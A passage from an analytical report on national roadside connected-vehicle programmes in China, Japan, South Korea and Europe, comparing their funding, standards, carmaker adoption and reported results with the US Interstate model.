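That is the safest rule, but it makes the station less valuable to a carmaker. A message that nobody accepts responsibility for can make a car more cautious, but it cannot justify removing a sensor or driving faster past the bus. The designs that save the most money by moving perception to the roadside need someone to accept responsibility when the roadside equipment is wrong. A government that built such a network could accept that responsibility by law and pay for the insurance, which would add another permanent cost to the programme.

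## National programmes in China, Japan, South Korea and Europe

Most American plans for roadside networks are still proposals, so the best evidence on government-led deployment comes from abroad. China has the largest programme. Its cities have installed tens of thousands of roadside devices, but its carmakers have mostly sold cars that cannot communicate with them. Japan, South Korea and the European countries have chosen narrower programmes.

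### Vehicle, road and cloud

Chinese officials call their approach "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Cars carry V2X radios, roadside equipment detects traffic and transmits messages, and a city-wide computing platform combines the data. A computer at the junction processes information that cars need immediately, such as the position of a hidden pedestrian. The city platform does slower work, such as analysing traffic across a district.

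In January 2024 five Chinese ministries invited cities to apply for pilots that would run until the end of 2026. They were the ministries for industry, public security (which runs the police), natural resources (which controls mapping), housing and transport. In an explanation printed by China Electronics News (中国电子报) in *开展应用试点工作 推动智能网联汽车产业化发展* (2024), the industry ministry called the approach an industry consensus but admitted that the investment model and construction standards for smart roads were unclear.

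China already had plenty of pilots. Sixteen cities in an earlier programme had equipped more than 2,000 key junctions, according to 5GAA's *V2X State of Play in China II* (2025). The ministry complained that such projects were fragmented, and wanted the new ones to share an architecture and cover whole areas of a city. Its main requirements were:

- full mobile network coverage, with at least 90% of traffic-signal controllers and signs online
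- sensors and computers at key junctions and stretches of road
- C-V2X radios in every vehicle that takes part, and in 50% of new vehicles
- a city platform that can exchange data with vehicles and roadside equipment
- a named organisation to run the system commercially

It is unclear which vehicles the 50% target covers. The ministry's explanation gives it in a sentence about buses and other public vehicles, but Gabriella's *China initiates pilot project for integrated vehicle-road-cloud applications in intelligent connected vehicles* applies it to new vehicles with at least Level 2 automation. Her summary also lists minimum sizes for particular projects, such as 200 smart passenger cars or ten car parks where cars can park themselves.

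The ministries named 20 cities in July 2024, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. They promised a unified standard framework by 2026, according to Caixin's *‘Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration’ Pilot Program to Include 20 Cities* (2024). Applicants needed a good local car industry and experience testing automated vehicles, so the programme started in places where it was more likely to succeed.

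Those conditions also show that the programme is industrial policy as well as transport policy. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024) reported that Nanjing planned to upgrade 3,700 junctions by 2026 and to build a connected-vehicle industry with annual revenue above 300 billion yuan ($42 billion). Such a city may buy roadside equipment to attract manufacturers, even if drivers gain little from it.

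### Who pays

Local governments pay for most of the construction. The Caixin article *'Vehicle-Road-Cloud' Integration Paves the Way for Autonomous Driving* (Liu and Qin, 2024) explains that government leads the construction of roadside equipment and cloud platforms, while the vehicle side depends on buyers, carmakers and public purchasing. Within about a month of the announcement, the cities had published plans worth more than 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion). The ministry's explanation mentions no earmarked tax and no fixed central government share of the cost.

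According to Caixin figures cited in Bork's *China*, a junction needs four to eight cameras, four radars and a lidar, which together cost about 500,000 yuan ($71,000). At that price, the hardware for Nanjing's 3,700 junctions would cost 1.85 billion yuan, before cables, labour and software.

Beijing had spent more than two billion yuan on 60 square kilometres of Yizhuang, a southern industrial district, or about 33 million yuan per square kilometre. Extending the system to the whole city would initially take an estimated ten billion yuan more. An executive of a Yizhuang company told China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2024) that the system would reach 3,000 square kilometres within two years. Spread over that area, ten billion yuan would come to 3.3 million per square kilometre, a tenth of the cost in Yizhuang. Outer districts have fewer junctions, but the network would probably also be much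 thinner.

Beijing and Shanghai can perhaps afford this. Bork writes that many provincial governments are already heavily in debt, and that the authorities have experimented with special government bonds to help. Borrowing suits long-lived roads better than electronics. A city that financed sensing stations with a 20-year bond and had to replace them every four years would still owe money on the first set when it bought the fifth.

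The stations' operating costs, which include electricity and fees to mobile networks and cloud companies, are a bigger worry. The industry ministry hoped for a "new interest-sharing business model" among state-owned platforms, carmakers and operators, according to Yicai's *China Rolls Out Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Trials Across 20 Cities*. In October 2025, *智能网联汽车网络技术路线图（2025-2030）*, an industry roadmap for vehicle networks, still listed the lack of a sustainable business model as one of the two main obstacles to direct V2X radio.

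### Official results for 2025 and 2026

The 20 cities had installed more than 60,000 devices and served more than 100,000 vehicles by July 2026, according to Guo (郭, 2026) in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*. If the actual totals are close to these figures, that is fewer than two vehicles per device. China has more than 350 million cars, so the programme had reached roughly one in 3,500.

The officials did not say what counts as a device. If each camera, radar and lidar counts separately, 60,000 of them would equip 4,600 to 6,700 junctions, and the hardware would cost 2.3 billion to 3.3 billion yuan. If a device is a complete set for one junction, the hardware would cost 30 billion yuan, as much as all the plans the cities had announced by August 2024 combined.

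The distance figures are equally hard to interpret. CCTV News (央视新闻), in *工信部：智能网联汽车迈入规模化应用新阶段* (2026), quotes an industry vice-minister's figure of 57,000 kilometres of road open for testing, but a road can be open for testing without any special equipment. The transport ministry said it had digitally upgraded more than 80,000 kilometres of trunk road, slightly more than the length of the American Interstates. The roadmap gives a nationwide total of only about 11,000 roadside units a year earlier. Even if all of them had been beside those trunk roads, they would have averaged about one every seven kilometres.

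Reported coverage can also grow very fast. According to 5GAA, Wuxi, the city with the first urban network of this kind, had several hundred kilometres of connected roads at the end of 2024. A year later, Shiyuan's (拾元, 2025) trade review, *2025车路云一体化年终总结*, gave a figure of 5,000 kilometres. The city may have built quickly, or the two sources may count different things.

None of these totals measures crashes avoided or time saved. The roadmap claims that sending signal timings to drivers has markedly improved traffic flow in Wuxi and Changsha, but gives no figures. At the end of 2024, more than 200 of Wuxi's junctions were sending their timings to Baidu Maps, an ordinary navigation app, so drivers could get them without a V2X radio.

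Shanghai's working group on connected vehicles reports in its review of 2025, *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026), that the city now offers live signal data from 7,600 junctions and has launched a V2X service for production cars on motorways and expressways. The 192 vehicles licensed for commercial demonstrations had completed about 556,000 orders, as many as Waymo's Californian fleet now completes in 11 days. At the port of Yangshan, automated trucks had driven more than 800,000 kilometres, but only about 5,200 of those with nobody on board.

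These figures show that Shanghai has a working data service and a modest automated fleet, but not how much the roadside equipment contributed to the trips or their safety, because the city has no comparison with similar vehicles that did not receive the data.

### Why carmakers held back

In their full headline, Liu and Qin ask why carmakers were not buying into the programme. Public money was funding the roadside equipment, but the vehicle equipment needed private customers. Bork quotes a Chinese economic newspaper as saying that "car companies are not very active" in the programme.

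Carmakers had a more attractive product to sell in Navigate on Autopilot, the usual Chinese name for software that steers a car along a planned route while a human watches. It works in any city the software can handle, whereas a function that relies on roadside stations stops working at the edge of the equipped area. One expert cited by Bork said that a car capable of Level 4 in one district and only Level 2 in the next was meaningless to carmakers, because they could not explain it to buyers or charge for it.

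The sales figures support this account. About 500,000 new passenger cars came with a C-V2X radio in 2024, or 2.21% of the market, according to ResearchInChina's *Vehicle-road-cloud Integration and C-V2X Industry Research Report, 2025* (2025). Guo reports that in the first part of 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 assistance and 34.2% had Navigate on Autopilot. Chinese buyers took up automation quickly, but mostly without the radio. Even if every car on a road dated from 2024, only about one pair in 2,000 could have exchanged messages directly.

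The roadmap describes carmakers as watching one another and hoping that somebody else will go first. This is the stag hunt again, except that road authorities have already equipped some roads, which has not yet been enough to persuade carmakers to follow. The network may still be too patchy, in which case finishing it would help. It is also possible that the messages add too little to a car that already drives well, and finishing the network would then waste more money. The figures so far are consistent with both explanations.

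China could have spent more on the vehicle side. Chen Shanzhi, the chief technology officer of a state-owned telecoms group, puts the cost of a V2X module at hundreds of yuan per car, according to *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety* (Li, 2024). At 500 yuan each, modules for all 22.6 million new passenger cars would cost 11.3 billion yuan a year. The 30 billion yuan that cities first announced would have paid for modules for more than two and a half years. Without roadside units, the cars would have had no infrastructure to communicate with, but if enough of them had modules, they could at least have warned one another.

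Safety ratings are a gentler way to encourage carmakers to fit radios. The 2024 version of C-NCAP, China's crash-test and safety rating, includes situations in which a radio can help, such as a car approaching from behind an obstruction. A manufacturer that wants a good score therefore has a reason to fit one, at no cost to the city.

Carmakers have recently shown more interest. Li Keqiang, an engineer at Tsinghua University, said in October 2026 that 22 companies had joined a common effort, up from 15. *车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局* (East Money 东方财富网, 2026) names BYD, Xiaomi and Toyota among them. The companies had 21 models in development tests, which may lead to sales but do not commit the companies to selling them.

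The programme's targets show that it is at an early stage. According to the news site Huanqiu (环球网), its backers aimed in 2025 to have 5G or V2X radio in more than half of new cars by the end of 2026, and at least one production model that used vehicle-road-cloud data. The first target is fairly easy because an ordinary 5G connection counts. The second requires only one model by the end of the three-year programme.

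The roadmap's 2030 target is direct V2X radio in 30% of new passenger cars, including every new car at Level 3 or above. ResearchInChina forecasts a little over 8% for 2028. If that forecast is right, the share would have to nearly quadruple in two years, which seems unlikely without a mandate or a subsidy.

### Different systems in different cities

China settled on C-V2X and so avoided the American contest between two radio technologies, but this did not produce a common system. Guo Xingrong, the chief technology officer of a company that builds roadside systems, told China Securities Journal in 2024 that local projects lacked a consistent architecture and standard roadside designs. Experts also complained of isolated city databases and inaccurate data.

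Li Keqiang blamed the way suppliers had built the systems, most of which did not separate the hardware, the shared platform and the applications into independent layers. A city that buys such a system as one package may be unable to add another company's warning service without rebuilding part of the system, and a carmaker may have to adapt its software to each city. Separate layers would let several applications share one set of cameras and let a city replace the cameras without replacing everything else.

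Message security has a similar gap. The roadmap says that companies have built separate systems for issuing digital certificates, and that no working national arrangement lets every system verify the others' certificates. A car may therefore be able to read a warning in another city but not verify who sent it.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that China's national standard for grading roadside equipment on city streets was still a draft in January 2026, when the pilots had less than a year to run. The American states, by contrast, had design standards for the Interstates by 1945, before they built most of the roads. China's cities had to buy equipment before the standard was finished, and some may now own equipment that falls short of the grade they need. However, a standard written in 2023 might have committed all 20 cities to the wrong design.

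### The case that roads complement cars

Chinese proponents present smart roads as a supplement to capable cars, not a replacement for them. Chen calls the vehicle's own intelligence the basis of the system. He argues that a car must be able to act on a message to benefit much from it, and that a more capable car can use information from beyond the range of its sensors. He also expects roadside computing to ease the growing demand on the car's computer.

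This is a good argument that vehicle-only driving and roadside equipment are not rivals, but it is less convincing economically. A more capable car can make better use of a message, but it also needs fewer messages because it can already handle most of the situations they describe.

Chen's practical proposal is fairly restrained. He praises Wuhan for building a "thin network" at key junctions and on highways, and wants early subsidies like the ones that helped electric cars. (The article gives the cost of equipping one crossroads as 200 million yuan, which must be a mistake. It is 400 times Caixin's hardware figure, and at that price Nanjing's junctions would cost 740 billion yuan.)

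A thin network would also suit cities that want the data for their own use. Nanjing's plan, *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*, lists city-wide traffic signal control and connected cars as main uses of the system. Better signal timing helps every driver, so a city could justify some of the sensors even if carmakers never use them.

### Whether Chinese robotaxis depend on the road

China's driverless services probably do not depend on roadside equipment, although some use it. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary of Liu and Qin's article, the robotaxi company Pony.ai receives signal data and blind-spot warnings in Beijing's demonstration zone. Momenta, which develops automated driving software, considers such infrastructure helpful but not essential, according to the same summary.

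Pony.ai praises the zone mostly for the approvals it gave the company. In Asia News Network's *China's self-driving tech fueled by innovation* (2024), a vice-president of Pony.ai says it moved its safety officer from the driver's seat to the passenger seat in April 2021 and to the back seat in July 2022, and ran fully driverless tests by the end of that year. It began charging fares in 2023. He says that government funding and policies raised companies' confidence and that the government shared their risks. A city could offer the same stepwise approvals without installing cameras.

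Chinese companies also operate abroad. In late 2025, WeRide began carrying paying passengers in Abu Dhabi with no one at the wheel, outside the reach of any Chinese city platform. Its cars in China may still benefit from roadside data, but no Chinese operator has published a comparison of the same cars with and without it.

### Japan's lane for night freight

Japan started with trucking, where a legal limit on drivers' overtime took effect in April 2024 and worsened a driver shortage. Two months later the government adopted a digital infrastructure plan spanning about ten years, which covers roads, drone routes and data on underground pipes.

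The plan's main motorway project is a priority lane for automated trucks on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, which links Tokyo with the Nagoya area. The lane runs for about 100 kilometres between service areas near Numazu and Hamamatsu. Trials began in March 2025, on weekday nights from 10 pm to 5 am. Roadside equipment sends the trucks information about merging vehicles, road works and fallen objects.

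The timetable avoids much of the unfairness of a dedicated lane. Trucks have priority for 35 hours a week (about a fifth of the time), when few commuters want the space. The section already had three lanes in each direction, so it did not need widening. If automated freight disappoints, the operator can return the lane to ordinary use.

Funding and ownership are also simpler in Japan than in the United States. Tolls pay for Japan's expressways. A public agency owns the roads and leases them to companies that operate and maintain them. An operator with toll revenue can fund repairs for as long as the road is open, although it still has to decide whether the electronics are worth the money.

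The results are preliminary. The first trucks had people on board, so the trials can test the messages but cannot yet show what a driverless freight service would gain. The lane is also much shorter than a typical long-distance trip. It covers only about a fifth of the roughly 500-kilometre route between the Tokyo and Osaka areas, where T2, a Japanese start-up, began commercial runs in July 2025 with a driver watching the road. Trucks must rely on their own sensors for the rest of the route.

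### South Korea's long choice of radio

South Korea began in 2014 with a national pilot on about 88 kilometres of road around Daejeon and Sejong. Seoul later fitted equipment to some 1,700 buses and taxis and connected 121 kilometres of its streets. Buses are good vehicles to equip early, partly because a public authority can equip hundreds of them with one decision.

In 2020 the government promised to extend the network to the country's main roads by 2025. But the transport ministry favoured a Wi-Fi-based radio similar to DSRC, while the science ministry favoured C-V2X. They tested both, and the government did not choose C-V2X until December 2023, with two years left in the original timetable. The delay kept the country from building a large network around the radio it later rejected. It also shows that a single national government can still struggle to settle a technical dispute when its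 ministries disagree.

The largest sum is for research. According to the roadmap, four ministries set up a fund of 1.1 trillion won (roughly $800 million) for vehicle software, communications, infrastructure, services and standards. This commitment differs from the Interstate programme because most of the research can produce useful knowledge even if South Korea never completes a roadside network. The country has working local services, but they do not show that a national network would benefit drivers or automated vehicles enough to justify building it.

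### Europe's shared services

C-Roads, a partnership of European governments and road operators founded in 2016, harmonises the messages that roadside units send to vehicles in different countries. Its members agree on how these messages should describe hazards and road works, and test whether vehicles from one country can process messages from equipment in another. National operators then decide what to buy and where to put it, and pay for it with their own money and some European Union grants.

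The partnership had installed more than 2,000 compatible stations by 2025, according to the roadmap. The European Union has about 75,000 kilometres of motorway, so even if every station stood beside a motorway, there would be an average of one every 37 kilometres. That is far too sparse for continuous sensing, but it can be enough for warnings if operators choose the stations' locations well. In Germany, some transmitters are mounted on the trailers that protect road crews, so they move with the roadworks.

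Europe has not required cars to use a single type of radio. In 2019 the European Commission proposed rules favouring a Wi-Fi-based type, but the member states rejected them. Volkswagen nevertheless began fitting that type to the Golf, one of Europe's most popular cars, around the same time. Many C-Roads services also reach drivers through mobile networks, so they do not depend on which radio a car has.

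C-Roads shows that independent road owners can agree on common services without a central builder. But nobody has to complete the network. A country that sees little benefit can install a few stations and stop, so a driver crossing Europe still can't count on receiving the warnings.

### How the four programmes compare with the Interstate model

| Part of the model | China | Japan | South Korea | Europe |
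|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | City pilots with national targets | National digital plan and trial routes | National goal for main roads | Agreed services, but no complete network to finish |
| Money | Mainly local budgets and borrowing | Public funds and toll-financed operators | National and local budgets, with a large research fund | National operators and EU grants |
| Standards | One radio family, but different city systems | National trials before wider use | One radio chosen after a long dispute | Common messages and more than one way to send them |
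| Builder | Cities and their contractors | Mainly expressway companies on the truck route | National and local road authorities | National road operators and cities |
| Owner | Mostly local public bodies | A public agency, for expressways | Public road authorities | Public bodies or road operators |
| Existing users | Few cars with V2X radio | Test trucks | Mostly trial vehicles, buses and taxis | Some new cars, plus drivers with connected apps |

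None of the four programmes has the combination that Congress put together in 1956. China comes closest in ambition, but it leaves much of the cost to cities that may struggle to pay. Japan has a steady source of money for its expressways but is starting with one corridor. All four lack the users that the Interstates had from the start.

The comparison can't show which policy works best. Chinese cities have powers over local companies and land that an American state lacks. Japan has an acute shortage of truck drivers, and European drivers cross national borders more often than Japanese or South Korean ones, so the same message service would have a different value in each place. The programmes also began at different times and report different things. China could have more equipment because of its policy, or because it has a huge car industry and cities that compete to host it.

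A comparison within China would remove some of these differences. Liu and Qin reported that cities left out of the first 20 were preparing plans for the next round. Researchers could match each pilot city with a similar one that had to wait, and compare how crashes, congestion and sales of cars with V2X radios changed after 2024. The match would be imperfect because the pilot cities already had stronger car industries, but the comparison would be much better evidence than the number of devices on the pilot cities' poles.
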